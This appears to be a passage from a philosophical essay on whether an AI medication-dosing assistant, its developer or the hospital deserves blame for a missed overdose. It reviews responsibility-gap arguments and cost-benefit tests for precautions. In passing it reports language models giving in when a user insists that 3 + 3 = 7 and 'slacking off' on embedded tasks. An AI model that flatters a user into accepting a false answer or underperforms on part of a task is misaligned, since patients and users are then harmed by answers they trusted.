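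An AI system's sensitivity to instructions can itself be a reason to exempt it from blame. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews findings that the values models express can change sharply with the wording of a prompt, and that their moral answers can be inconsistent across cases. It counts this as evidence against robust moral competence. If one line of text can reverse what a system appears to value, it is doubtful that the system has values of its own. This argument applies better to changes in values than to changes in accuracy, since a pharmacist who catches more errors after getting a better checklist is not exempt from blame.

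A more practical objection is that blaming a model accomplishes nothing. The forum post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* points out that, before language models, anything that could reason could also answer for itself, so nobody had to ask whether something could do one without the other. A commenter replies that language models cannot make amends, pay penalties or be compelled to do anything, and do not persist as one coherent thing. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, adds that a penalty is supposed to shape future behavior, and that although developers can "improve" a model, this leaves open what its best behavior would be. She also argues that a model could at most be responsible for single pieces of text, so the assistant might answer for one approval but not for a pattern of 40 misses a month.

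### Blame without punishment

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, defend a limited kind of blame for machines. Philosophers call it attributability, and an agent is blameworthy in this sense if its conduct reveals something bad about it. We can then judge it ruthless, for example, and disapprove of what it did. This kind of blame does not involve resentment or license punishment.

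Altehenger and colleagues compare a human taxi driver with a self-driving taxi. Travis, the human driver, cares only about profit. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane. He cannot drive around the man, turning back would take time, and nobody is watching, so he runs him over. Tesber, the self-driving taxi, has profit as its main goal. It detects the man, infers that running him over is the most efficient option, and does so. Travis is plainly ruthless, and Altehenger and colleagues see no relevant difference that would excuse Tesber.

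The obvious objection is that a car can fail to care only metaphorically. They answer with an account by Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, on which caring about something means desiring it for its own sake. On this account, an agent is blameworthy if its lack of a desire for what is right or good explains its behavior. On one standard theory of desire, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever seems likely to bring it about. On another, a desire is a state whose function is to cause such behavior, and a designer can supply that function. A third identifies desires with reward systems that strengthen whatever behavior led to a result. Tesber could have desires on all three. A fourth ties desire to feelings, and they claim only that nobody can yet rule out that Tesber has desires in that sense.

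The missing desire must also explain what happened. Crops can fail because the rains did not arrive, but not because aliens did not bring eternal life to Earth, since only the rain could easily have come. Tesber's programmers could easily have given it a desire not to kill people, so the lack of one explains the death. A toddler or a dog could not easily have had such a desire, and so is not to blame. On this account, the fact that a machine is easy to change, which makes its failures preventable, is part of the case for blaming it.

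Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä object that engineers give robots their goals, so robots resemble people manipulated into having a bad character. Altehenger and colleagues reply that Travis would still be ruthless if evil neuroscientists had made him so, even though his history might make it unfair to sanction him. Not having chosen its goals therefore does not excuse a robot from blame in the attributability sense, but it may still count against harsher blame.

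However, Tesber detected the man, whereas the dosing assistant never worked out that the dose was ten times too high. Altehenger and colleagues do not discuss failures of this kind. On their account, the assistant would be blameworthy only if a stronger desire to protect patients would have led it to recalculate. If it cared about patients as much as it should and misread a decimal point, the error would not be due to a missing desire.

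Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, consider what purpose blaming AI systems could serve. They exclude retribution, partly because they reject it in general and partly because blame is unlikely to hurt current systems. But blame could serve as feedback for a system able to learn from it. It also lets people protest, show solidarity with a victim, and discuss with one another what was wrong, as they still discuss the conduct of long-dead slaveholders. It lets people revise their relationships, too. In their example, an AI system takes over a butler's staff planning, begins to neglect it to look for online bargains, and loses its users' trust.

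These purposes give only weak support for blaming the dosing assistant. Replacing the butler program looks much like returning a faulty product, which Smart would call grading. Protest has the same value whether or not its target could have done better, so it cannot help distinguish preventable failures from others. Altehenger and Menges claim only that we have some reason to blame AI systems, which other reasons may outweigh. They take seriously the worry that the real culprit might escape blame, and answer that sometimes there is no other culprit, or none within reach when a victim needs support. But the injured patient can complain to the hospital, which can change the instructions.

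### Responsibility as commitment

In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) looks for a test of responsibility that does not depend on finding beliefs or desires inside a machine. He argues that responsible agents have commitments to norms such as honesty or the rules of the road. A committed agent can make mistakes, but it keeps adjusting how it pursues its goal as its limits change.

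He calls this capacity meta-reflection and defines it in terms of constraints, which include any material fact that limits a system's performance, such as its memory or the text currently in its context. A strategy is resource-rational if, for a given goal and environment, it is the best one available to a system with those constraints. A system is meta-reflective if it stays resource-rational when someone changes its constraints. If it gets more memory, for instance, it must switch to whatever strategy is now best.

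On this account, commitments can be stronger or weaker. Someone who gives up veganism only when starving is more committed than someone who also gives it up to be polite. One system has a stronger commitment than another if the constraints that defeat it are a proper subset of those that defeat the other. Fleig-Goldstein finds weak commitments in language models already. When a user insisted that 3 + 3 = 7, GPT-3 would often agree, whereas its successor GPT-4 kept giving the right answer. Some image generators, by contrast, have apologized for drawing an elephant in a room that should contain none, and then drawn another.

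Fleig-Goldstein uses constraints to sort failures. If a driver misses a change in the speed limit because another car is overtaking dangerously, the mistake is excusable. If he misses it because he is upset about work, he deserves a ticket but is forgivable. If he keeps driving drunk, he shows that he is not competent to hold a license. Fleig-Goldstein suggests that the sorting depends mainly on whether the agent could improve. It is unreasonable to expect people to have perfect memories, so some forgetting is excusable, but an agent that cannot improve enough is not competent and so not morally accountable.

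This rule gives an awkward result for the dosing assistant if it retains nothing from one order to the next. Its limits are then excusable because it could not have improved them, but that same inability to improve undermines its competence. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that people will have to decide anew which of a machine's unfamiliar limits to tolerate. His approach suggests a useful experiment, which is to show the assistant the missed overdose and then give it similar orders in the same session. If it apologizes but misses the next overdose, it probably lacks the commitment that blame would require.

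### The instruction: circumstance or part of the agent?

If the assistant passes the correct test of agency, whatever that is, then whether poor instructions excuse it depends on whether they are part of its circumstances or part of the assistant itself.

The hospital can replace the instructions without changing the model, which suggests that the instructions are part of the model's circumstances. timfduffy similarly compares a model's weights (the numbers set by training) to human genes and its context to a human's environment. On this reading, the hospital's text is like a checklist that an employer gives a pharmacist. The model's better results with the recalculation line show that it has a general ability, but not that it had an opportunity to use that ability on this order.

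We could test whether the assistant had the opportunity to catch the overdose by running the same order many times. If it misses the overdose on all 100 runs under the hospital's instructions but on only 5 of 100 with the extra line, the missing line removed the opportunity, and a capacitarian should accept the excuse. If it instead misses the overdose on 10 of 100 runs under the original instructions, it had about as good an opportunity as the goalkeeper who let in an easy ball. But only a random draw separated the failed run from the 90 successful ones, and Levy thinks that kind of chance cannot support blame. People's lapses may be partly random too, but people can often prepare for them by leaving themselves a reminder.

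Others treat instructions as part of the agent. Dai, applying Christian List and Philip Pettit's definition of agency, counts the user's prompt as part of a model's motivational state, although she denies that models are moral agents. Some software uses a similar idea. Nous Research's *Prompt Assembly* describes how the company's Hermes agent software divides its standing instructions into three tiers. The first contains the agent's "identity", loaded from a file called SOUL.md, and guidance on using tools. The second contains project files and instructions from whoever is running the agent, and the third contains changing material such as memories and the time. A hospital's recalculation line would probably go in the second tier. Developers evidently use instructions both to set a character and to describe a job, though calling a file SOUL.md does not settle whether its instructions are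 part of the agent.

If the instructions are part of the agent, the missed overdose is its own failure, and "nobody told me to recalculate" is no better an excuse than "I was brought up to be careless". But the model with the extra line of instructions is then a different agent, so its success no longer shows that this one could have done better. Moore and Hurd raised the same difficulty about imagining a less clumsy person in place of a negligent one. If the instructions are instead part of the circumstances, the other model's success is still evidence that this one had the ability, but it may not have had the opportunity. Either way, the system is not blameworthy merely because another instruction would have worked.

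An instruction's content seems a better guide than where the software stores it. "Recalculate each dose" is a workplace procedure, and a pharmacist is the same person before and after receiving it. "Put speed ahead of safety" sets priorities, much like Tesber's goal of profit. Even then, if the model pursues speed only because it is disposed to obey, it does not desire speed for its own sake. The flaw in its character, if it has one, would be a readiness to obey at patients' expense.

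The answer also depends on what we count as the assistant. timfduffy leans towards blaming the running instance, because models carry little or no memory between conversations. An instance has its instructions from the start, so they are more like its upbringing than a change in its circumstances. But if every order starts a new instance, the one that missed the overdose ended soon afterwards, and a complaint typed the next day reaches a different one.

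Even if the instructions a hospital writes count as part of the assistant, blaming the assistant reduces the hospital's blame only if there is a fixed amount of blame to share. Altehenger and colleagues explicitly allow that Tesber's designers or users may be blameworthy as well.

### Fixed and self-set effort

A limit on computing effort is more clearly a circumstance, just as a deadline is not part of a worker's character. If the hospital sets the model to answer without reasoning first, the assistant resembles a pharmacist who has ten seconds for each order.

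Being rushed excuses people only for failing to do what they had no time to do. In the dosing example, the recalculation line prevents most of the misses without a change in the effort setting, so the low setting alone does not explain them. Fleig-Goldstein's test also depends on how the system uses the resources it has. Under a tight token cap, an assistant that used its tokens on arithmetic would show more commitment to patients than one that used them on a polite summary.

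Rushed people often have other options. A pharmacist with no time to check an order can send it back marked "unchecked". If the software lets the assistant refer orders to a human and the assistant approves the overdose anyway, the cap may excuse its failure to find the error but not its approval. If the software accepts only an approval or a rejection, the cap is a better excuse for the approval.

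A model that sets its own reasoning effort has a weaker excuse than one whose effort is fixed. According to developers' documentation, GPT-5.1's default setting fixes reasoning at zero, while Anthropic's models partly set how much they reason within the level the customer picks.

A model that skips the reasoning altogether because an order looks simple resembles the mother who drove past the day-care exit, since it could not have decided to check without first noticing that there was something to check. But one that starts to recalculate and stops halfway is closer to a careless person, because it has already noticed.

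People who cut corners usually gain something, such as finishing early, and we resent them for putting it ahead of others' safety. The assistant has no obvious reason to hurry. But if its developer rewarded short reasoning during training, then on the reward theory that Altehenger and colleagues discuss, the model might have something like a desire for brevity. Stopping early could then show that it gave brevity more weight than the patient. Fleig-Goldstein cites evidence that language models do worse on a task when it is part of a larger one, and calls this "slacking off". This would matter for an assistant that checks doses while also filling in forms, but the drop in performance alone is not enough to identify its cause.

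### Verdicts on the missed overdose

Two versions of the dosing case show how the theories differ. In the first, the hospital sets a low cap on effort and leaves out the recalculation line. In the second, it includes the line and allows plenty of effort, but the model begins to check the dose, stops early and approves the order. Except in the first row, the verdicts assume that the assistant is a moral agent. Most of these theories concern human lapses, so the verdicts extend them to software by analogy.

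| Theory | Low cap, no recalculation line | Line included, model stops early |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption for lack of commitments | Exempt | Exempt |
| Volitionism | Has an excuse | Has an excuse, unless it judged that it ought to continue |
| Dormant-belief views | Probably has an excuse, since it had the figures but had not drawn the conclusion | Probably to blame, since it had the instruction and the figures |
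| Capacitarian view | To blame only if it would usually catch this error under these settings | To blame, if it usually completes such checks |
| Rudy-Hiller's 2019 view | Has an excuse, since nothing warned it | To blame, if the line gave it enough warning |
| Quality of will | Has an excuse | To blame only if stopping early shows too little concern for patients |
| Performance mistakes | Doubtful, since it had no plan to recalculate | To blame, since it failed to carry out a sound plan |
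| Commitment theory | Excusable | Forgivable, or not accountable if it cannot correct itself |

On most theories, the assistant has an excuse in the first version, although the failure was easy to prevent. The second version is harder to excuse, but several of the verdicts against the assistant depend on facts that would be difficult to establish. If its written reasoning contained "I ought to finish this calculation, but I will skip it", a volitionist would have something like the knowing wrongdoing that Rosen thinks we can rarely detect in people, whereas "This looks routine, so there is no need to finish" would show only a change of mind. But the written reasoning may be a poor guide to what determined the answer.

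Sliwa describes excuses of different strengths, but they matter less here than they do for people. An assistant with no money and no memory of the order can do little more than generate an explanation when asked, so it has few duties to make amends that an excuse could reduce.

Tracing the failure to an earlier choice does not justify blaming the assistant either, because an assistant that starts each order afresh has no earlier choice to trace it to. The hospital and the developer made the choices about the recalculation line and the effort setting.

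## Arguments about developers: does lack of control over the particular output excuse them?

Even if the dosing assistant has an excuse or an exemption, people chose its instructions and its effort setting. They can also plead lack of control, because nobody at the developer or the hospital decided to approve the overdose. Philosophers have debated this plea since 2004, when Matthias claimed in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible.

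### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias starts with ordinary machines. An operator learns from the manual what a machine will do in normal use, and so gains control over it and takes on responsibility for it. A man who uses a candle properly and still burns his house down is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

Matthias thinks this division fails for machines that keep learning in use. In one of his examples, an elevator system that has adapted to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting at great cost. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible, because the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented that particular wait.

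Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has reasons for the attack, such as the military burden of guarding prisoners, and a human who did the same would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow argues that the more such a machine acts on its own ends, the less responsible its programmers and commanders are. He adds that we could insist on holding the officer responsible, but we would then sometimes blame him for actions he did not control (quoted in Danaher 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*).

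Together, the two papers support this argument:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. Once a learning or autonomous machine is running, nobody can predict its particular actions or has enough control over them.
3. The machine itself is not a proper target of blame.
4. Some of the harms these machines do call for blame.
5. So some harms call for blame although nobody is to blame for them.

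Matthias thinks society cannot realistically give up such machines. Sparrow thinks armies should not use them, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.

Neither writer had language models in mind, and the argument fits the dosing assistant less well than it fits their own cases. Matthias's elevators change as they run, so the manufacturer never tests the system that eventually fails. The assistant's weights stay fixed between updates, so its developer can test the same model that the hospital will use and measure how often it misses an error. Sparrow says that weapons which merely find their own way to a target raise no new ethical question. An assistant that takes its aims from a hospital's instructions is more like those weapons than like the vengeful aircraft. Still, nobody could predict or control the particular approval that injured the patient,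 which is all the second premise requires.

### Control through the decision to start

In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) argues that people do have control over autonomous machines. He imagines a car factory that runs by itself once a person presses a button. One day a part is missing, and the robots adapt the design and build a car that nobody planned. He argues that the robots decided nothing, because they were only carrying out the cycle that the person started. In his view, however adaptable an AI system is, it needs someone to activate it and give it a purpose. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon therefore has control through the choice to launch it, and can foresee that it may make mistakes.

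Starting a system is a controlled act, and it makes someone a candidate for blame. But a hospital performs the same act whether it installs a carefully tested assistant or an untested one, so we still need to know what precautions it took. Calderonio claims only that his argument may narrow the responsibility gap.

Calderonio's reply also applies more to the hospital than to the developer. He allows that Sparrow may still be right to compare blaming programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. But the comparison seems wrong for the developer of the dosing assistant, who could test it on 100,000 orders before release and change its default settings afterwards, whereas parents cannot test or adjust their children in this way.

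### Responsibility without control over the event

A more direct reply is that people can be responsible for events they did not control. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and badly injures a cyclist. He could not control the car during the seizure, but he chose to drive knowing that he might have one and what it might lead to. The chapter treats the commander who deploys an autonomous weapon in the same way.

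This is tracing, and it allows a weaker version of the first premise that requires people to have controlled either the harm or an earlier choice that led to it. Matthias notes in a footnote that an elevator manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning about their dangers, but he calls this "a different point". That point is central when a developer is accused over a missed overdose.

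Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* goes further and drops the requirement of control. He understands responsibility as answerability, the obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to those it affected. He holds that people are answerable for a harm if they helped to cause it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that kind, even if they took every reasonable precaution.

Kiener's main example, from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but it would be callous of him to dismiss the death as nothing to do with him. Kiener explains this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that when we fail to do what we had reason to do, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. The driver had reason to avoid hitting anyone, and the next best thing is to face the parents, tell them what happened and assure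 them that he took care.

Engineers, testers, safety consultants and users all have obligations to guard against harm from an AI system, and many of them contribute to that harm when it happens. Kiener concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsibility. This creates its own problem, because it is impractical to demand answers from everyone and unfair to single out a few.

Someone who thinks there is a gap in blame can accept all this, because a person can be answerable without being to blame. Kiener responds by asking why anyone would still need blame once a fair system of answerability was in place, though he allows for blame if people's answers reveal a fault. On his account, the developer in the overdose case has to explain to the patient why the recalculation line was missing, as well as saying that it did not control the output. That explanation may show that the developer was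 careless.

### Whether the harm calls for blame

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, reject the claim that some of these harms call for blame even though nobody can be blamed for them. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it, and that there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. They conclude that if blame is fitting, somebody can be blamed, so the idea of a responsibility gap is contradictory.

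Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the idea of a responsibility gap appeals to people because they forget that a bad event may be nobody's fault, and that someone far from the scene may be indirectly to blame. If a saboteur damages your car and you crash, the saboteur is to blame although you were driving. Likewise, the engineers and other "enablers" of a self-driving car may be to blame for a crash if they were negligent. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also reject Sparrow's comparison of the machine with a human war criminal. They argue that a machine that is not a moral agent is more like a young child, and nobody is troubled when a young child is not to blame.

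They think the real defect is a gap in control. A system has a control gap if the control it exercises falls short of the control it should have, or should imitate if it is not a moral agent. It has such a gap exactly when it exposes others to a morally unacceptable risk. Its enablers have a duty to close the gap by making the system a moral agent, giving people meaningful control over it, building in safety barriers, or restricting where it operates. All but the first are practical for the dosing assistant. The hospital could send doubtful orders to a pharmacist, the developer could add a hard limit on doses of dangerous drugs, and a regulator could confine the assistant to safer drugs.

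The argument that gaps are incoherent proves less than it seems to, because it relies on a definition of "fitting" under which blame can be fitting only if somebody can bear it. Gap theorists can describe their problem without that word. The account of control gaps is more useful because it changes what the developer is blamed for. The developer's fault is releasing a system with an unacceptable risk, and the developer did control that decision.

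The handbook chapter adds that a gap might not matter much even if it existed, because one purpose of blame is prevention, and a programmer can often fix a system without anyone being to blame for its errors. This is true of the dosing assistant, which needs one more line of text. But someone has to notice that the line is missing before a patient is hurt, and the prospect of blame gives developers a reason to check.

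### What gap theorists can still answer

Da Silva's *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* (2024) strengthens the gap theorists' position by treating gaps as a matter of degree. On this view, a gap exists if standard theories justify assigning less responsibility than seems appropriate, even if they justify assigning some. Da Silva also warns that small changes to a case can make an easy solution fail.

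Da Silva uses one of Matthias's examples, a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no expert is available. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer but accepted more false alarms in return, and false alarms can do serious financial and emotional damage. Many people would say that the company that made the program is responsible for them. Da Silva asks readers to imagine instead that several people built the program in a garage, each working on a part. They do not form a company or any other group that could be responsible as a whole, and each may have done too little wrong to account for all the harm.

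Some failures can be prevented only if the parties involved combine what they know. Suppose a developer knows that telling its model to recalculate improves the model's arithmetic, but does not know that a particular hospital's order forms make misplaced decimal points likely. The hospital knows about its forms but not about the instruction. Together they could easily have prevented a resulting overdose, but neither could have done so alone.

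The best reply is that the developer and the hospital each had reason to consult the other. A developer that sells a dosing product should find out how hospitals write orders, and a hospital should tell its supplier where errors come from. If a short conversation would have revealed the problem, the recalculation line was within reach of both. A responsibility gap remains only if we could not reasonably have expected them to have that conversation.

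Gap theorists are also right about the failures that remain after everyone has taken reasonable care. Even at its best settings, the assistant misses 4 dangerous errors a month, and perhaps nobody is to blame for those. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call them accidents, while someone who thinks there should always be a person to blame when a patient is injured would call them a gap. Either way, they are not preventable in the sense defined earlier, so they don't excuse a developer that left out the line.

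### Tracing the overdose to the developer's choices

Matthias seems to have shifted his attention towards companies since 2004. According to The Irish Times (2023), he thinks closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple. A developer controls at least four things that affect how often its product fails.

The developer controls testing, so if it never tried the assistant on orders with misplaced decimal points, it may be at fault for not knowing about the 40 misses. It also sets the default effort level and the default instructions, which many customers will never change. It controls release too, and can delay the product, restrict its use, or publish the miss rate so that hospitals know what they are buying.

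Philosophers disagree about which earlier choices can support blame, but the disagreement matters less for a company that tests its products than for a person who forgets something. Rudy-Hiller (2019) excused the mother who missed the day-care exit because she had no warning, but that reasoning excuses few developers. A developer whose tests showed 40 misses, and whose engineers had found the recalculation line, had a warning and a remedy. It also had months to act, while the mother had only a single drive in which to remember.

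Even volitionists, who require knowing wrongdoing, might find it in a company's records, such as the minutes of a meeting where someone recommended the extra line and someone else postponed it. But it may be hard to say who in the company knew. The tester who found the line may have reported it properly, and the manager who approved the release may never have seen the report. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks note that many writers treat companies as moral agents, partly because small individual failings can add up to a serious wrong. If those writers are right, the company can be to blame even if no employee is.

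Tracing also requires that the earlier fault contributed to this injury. Investigators could check this by rerunning the patient's order with and without the recalculation line, as they would to test the assistant's opportunity. If the assistant misses the overdose about as often either way, the developer was still careless towards patients in general, but that carelessness probably did not injure this patient.

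### Foreseeing a type of failure or this very one

Matthias requires a responsible agent to know the particular facts surrounding the action. If that means facts about this order and this patient, hardly any developer is ever to blame. But not knowing which cyclist he would hit does not excuse the driver with epilepsy. The handbook chapter holds that, to be responsible, users of autonomous cars and weapons need to foresee only the kinds of accident that can happen, not when or where. If they do not know the kinds, they usually should, just as a driver should know that she must stop at a red light.

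But a kind of failure can be too broad for foreseeing it to make a developer blameworthy. Every developer knows that its system "may make errors", as Calderonio's commander does. If that were enough, developers would be to blame for every failure, however careful they had been. Foresight matters because it allows someone to take a precaution, so the developer has to foresee a kind of failure narrow enough to suggest one, and "may make errors" is too general for that. By contrast, a developer who knows that its system misses tenfold errors unless told to recalculate can give it that instruction.

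Some failures are of a type that the developer could not reasonably have identified. For example, the assistant might read the number in a new drug's brand name as a dose. If no sensible testing program would have found this before release, the developer has an excuse, but it is ignorance rather than lack of control. The handbook chapter accepts that there may be a responsibility gap in such cases. The excuse no longer holds after the first report of the problem, because later failures of the same type are then foreseeable.

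### How much precaution is reasonable

Foreseeing a type of failure does not oblige a developer to prevent it at any price. One way to decide which precautions it should take, which some courts also use in some form, is to compare the cost of each precaution with the expected harm it avoids. Let M be the expected number of misses a month under the current settings, M′ the number under the proposed settings, H the average harm done by a miss, and B the extra monthly cost. The change is required if

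(M − M′) × H > B.

Most missed errors do no harm, because a nurse notices or the patient tolerates the dose. If 1 miss in 100 causes a serious injury that we value at $500,000, and the rest do no harm, then H, the average harm per miss, is $5,000.

| Change | Errors avoided a month | Harm avoided a month | Extra cost a month | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the recalculation line | 30 | $150,000 | Almost nothing | Yes |
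| Then use fivefold effort, at $0.02 more per order | 6 | $30,000 | $2,000 | Yes |
| Then use fivefold effort, at $0.50 more per order | 6 | $30,000 | $50,000 | No |

The extra effort is worth up to 30 cents an order, averaged over all the hospital's orders. The two changes need separate comparisons because together they would avoid $180,000 of harm for $50,000, and the extra effort would seem justified by errors that the free line had already prevented.

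Even at 50 cents an order, the developer should still check whether the extra effort is worthwhile for some orders. Suppose that 5 of the 6 errors occur among 10,000 orders for high-risk drugs. Extra effort on those orders alone costs $5,000 a month and avoids $25,000 of harm, so it is required. The costs should also include false alarms. If the recalculation line made the assistant wrongly stop 2,000 orders a month, and each took $10 of a pharmacist's time to clear, the false alarms would cost $20,000 a month, still far less than the harm the line avoids.

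A developer that passes this test has a justification for its settings, since it took the risk it had reason to take. This is a different and better defense than lack of control. A developer that fails the test is not excused by the fact that it did not choose the output, because it is blamed for the settings, which it did choose. Lack of control over the output therefore does very little to excuse the developer.

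### Rights and the price of safety

Many people will object that patients have a right to safety, and that nobody may injure them to save computing costs. At 50 cents an order, the extra effort would prevent one serious injury about every 17 months, at a cost of about $830,000 per injury prevented. By declining to pay, the hospital and developer save money for themselves and accept that some patient will be badly hurt. Sparrow similarly argues that using land mines and other indiscriminate weapons shows deep disrespect for the people killed, because nobody who uses them takes responsibility for deciding who dies.

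A right to safety cannot be a right to no risk, however, because human pharmacists also miss errors, and a hospital that tolerated none would have to stop giving drugs. Patients more plausibly have a right to a decent level of care. That right can limit the comparison of costs without replacing it. For instance, it could forbid using an assistant that misses more errors than the pharmacists it replaces, however cheap it is, and require the hospital to compensate patients who are injured even when this standard is met.

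It could also change the value we give to the harm. Patients do not choose the assistant's effort level and may not share in the savings, which is a reason to count their injuries more heavily than injuries from risks people take for their own benefit. If we count them double, the 6 errors count as $60,000 of harm a month, and the test requires the extra effort even at 50 cents. The objection succeeds against a careless use of the test, in which the firm sets the value of a patient's injury to suit itself. But cost still matters, because the hospital cannot spend the same money on both checking orders and other needs, such as more nurses.

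Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also leave room for a stricter standard for machines. They compare a drunk driver with a sober one who has an accident because the sun is in her eyes. The sober driver's accident falls within a risk we accept. They suggest the acceptable risk may be lower for a machine, because we forgive people for flaws that are part of being human, and a machine's flaws may not be inherent in the same way.

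### Weak systems and negligent falsehoods

The cost test compares one product's settings only with each other, so a developer can pass it with a poor model. If the best available settings still miss 10 errors a month and the model cannot do better, the developer passes. The developer could even benefit from knowing less about what its model might do.

Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose a standard in *Truthful AI* (2021) that closes this loophole for false statements. They want AI systems to avoid negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where it should have been feasible for an AI system to recognize this. The standard is meant to be easier to apply than a ban on lying, because nobody has to find out what the system believed or intended. Because a system is judged by what its peers can do, a firm can't escape the standard by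 selling a weak one.

Suppose competing assistants at a similar price miss only 3 errors a month, and nearly all of them catch an order for a tenfold overdose. If the hospital's assistant says such an order is safe, the statement is a negligent falsehood, even if no change of settings would have prevented it. The developer should then have improved the model, stopped it from making such statements, or kept it off the market.

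The standard has limits as a guide to blame. If every firm sells weak assistants, comparing them with each other will excuse them all. A rival that costs 100 times as much is not a fair comparison either, so deciding what was "feasible" still requires judgments about cost. An assistant could also avoid falsehoods by marking every order "not verified", which would be truthful but useless. And because the standard classifies statements, we still have to trace a negligent falsehood to something the developer did.

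### Instructions that other people write

Developers can also argue that someone else wrote the instructions. If the hospital chose the words that led to the overdose, then the hospital had some of the control, and perhaps so did the doctor who typed the order.

On Matthias's account of manuals, a manufacturer hands over control by telling the operator what the machine will do. No manual can list everything a language model will output, but a developer can publish miss rates, recommend instructions that reduce them, and warn against settings it found dangerous. A hospital that ignores this advice takes on much of the responsibility. If the developer kept the recalculation line to itself, it never handed over the control it now says the hospital had. The handbook chapter makes a similar point about a soldier who orders a drone to fire because of false information the drone supplied. He is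 still responsible, but less than if he had fired a pistol. A hospital that relied on an inaccurate miss rate is in the same position.

Kiener, following the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, argues that a person's responsibility does not shrink when others share it. In Kiener's example, Carol designs software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, and it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres with less grip in the wet. The car crashes only because the software's mistake and the tyres combine, and Carol and Dan are each answerable for the crash, though perhaps to different degrees.

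Two omissions can combine in the same way. Suppose the hospital left out the recalculation line and the developer set a low default effort. If correcting either omission would have caught the overdose, then each omission was necessary for the injury, and each party could have prevented it alone. If catching the overdose required correcting both, each party can truthfully say that its own change would have made no difference. Kiener considers an equivalent case, in which each of two actions is enough to cause a crash, and argues that both people are fully responsible. The presence of another cause is not an excuse, because otherwise two careless parties could each escape blame by pointing to the other.

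Gong (2025), in *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, suggests assigning responsibility mainly to people who voluntarily did something that made the situation uncontrolled and who expected to benefit personally. In the overdose case, that would mean the developer, which earns money from the assistant, and the hospital, which saves money on staff, rather than the nurse who gives the dose. That seems fair, but benefit is an imperfect guide, because a charity that gave away an untested dosing assistant could be reckless without expecting any profit.

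Users can also contribute to a failure. A hurried doctor might add "answer in one word" to the notes on an order, and so stop the model from writing out the arithmetic. The doctor has no reason to know that this is dangerous, but the developer does, because it knows how the model works and that people ask for short answers. The developer could have made the assistant recalculate the dose regardless of the notes. Someone who deliberately words an order to get a fatal dose approved is more like the saboteur in Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's example, and bears most of the blame. The developer may still share the blame if such tricks were well known and easy to block.

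### Equal care and unequal results

Imagine two firms that take equal care. Each supplies one hospital with an assistant that misses 4 dangerous errors a month, and 1 miss in 100 causes a serious injury. Over a year, each firm has about a 38 percent chance of seriously injuring at least one patient. One of them does, and the other does not.

The Control Principle discounts whatever depends on luck, so it implies that the two firms are equally to blame, or equally blameless if both took adequate care. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's account suggests that if both assistants had control gaps, both firms are directly to blame for those gaps, although one gap stayed latent. Only the unlucky firm is also indirectly to blame for an injury. It is therefore to blame for more, even though it did not take a worse risk.

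Kiener explains why the unlucky firm should still behave differently from the lucky one, which has nobody to answer to. Like the lorry driver, the unlucky firm owes the patient an account of what happened, even if it did nothing wrong.

A bad result can also be evidence of poor care. Suppose half of all such firms leave out the recalculation line and the extra effort, and so miss 40 errors a month, while the other half miss 4. In any one month, a careless firm has about a 33 percent chance of causing a serious injury, and a careful firm about 4 percent. If all we know is that a firm seriously injured someone last month, there is about a 90 percent chance that it was careless. This justifies an investigation, and some suspicion until it ends. If the investigation shows that the firm was as careful as its rivals, the injury is no longer a reason to blame it more than them. A month without a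 serious injury shouldn't reassure anyone either, because careless firms have such months about two-thirds of the time.

Luck matters much less for a large developer. If it supplies assistants to 500 hospitals and each assistant misses 40 errors a month, about 200 patients will be seriously injured every month. Adding the recalculation line would reduce that to about 50. The developer's choice of settings largely determines how many patients are injured, even though chance determines which ones.

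## Experiments on models: how many failures disappear with better instructions or more computing effort?

The dosing assistant's improvement from 40 misses a month to 10, and then to 4, is only an illustration. Researchers have measured how real models' answers change when the instructions change or the models reason for longer. Some improvements are as large as the assistant's, but some changes make the answers worse. These measurements cover hundreds or thousands of cases together, while a dispute about blame usually concerns one.

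### From a failure rate to one failure

Suppose investigators know that the recalculation line cuts the expected number of misses from 40 a month to 10, and know nothing special about the order that injured the patient. The line must then prevent at least 30 of the original 40 misses. It prevents exactly 30 if the assistant would have missed all 10 remaining orders without it, and more than 30 if some of those 10 are orders the assistant would otherwise have caught. The chance that the line would have prevented this particular miss is therefore at least 30 in 40, or 75%.

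In general, let q₀ be the failure rate under the settings in use and q₁ the rate under the alternative settings. Given that a failure happened, the probability P that the alternative would have prevented it satisfies

1 − q₁/q₀ ≤ P ≤ (1 − q₁)/q₀.

A lower limit below 0 counts as 0, and an upper limit above 1 counts as 1. The upper limit matters only when failures are common. If 1,000 orders a month contain a dangerous error, the upper limit is far above 1 and rules nothing out. If only 45 do, the assistant with the line catches 35 of them, so the line can prevent at most 35 of the original 40 failures, or 87.5%.

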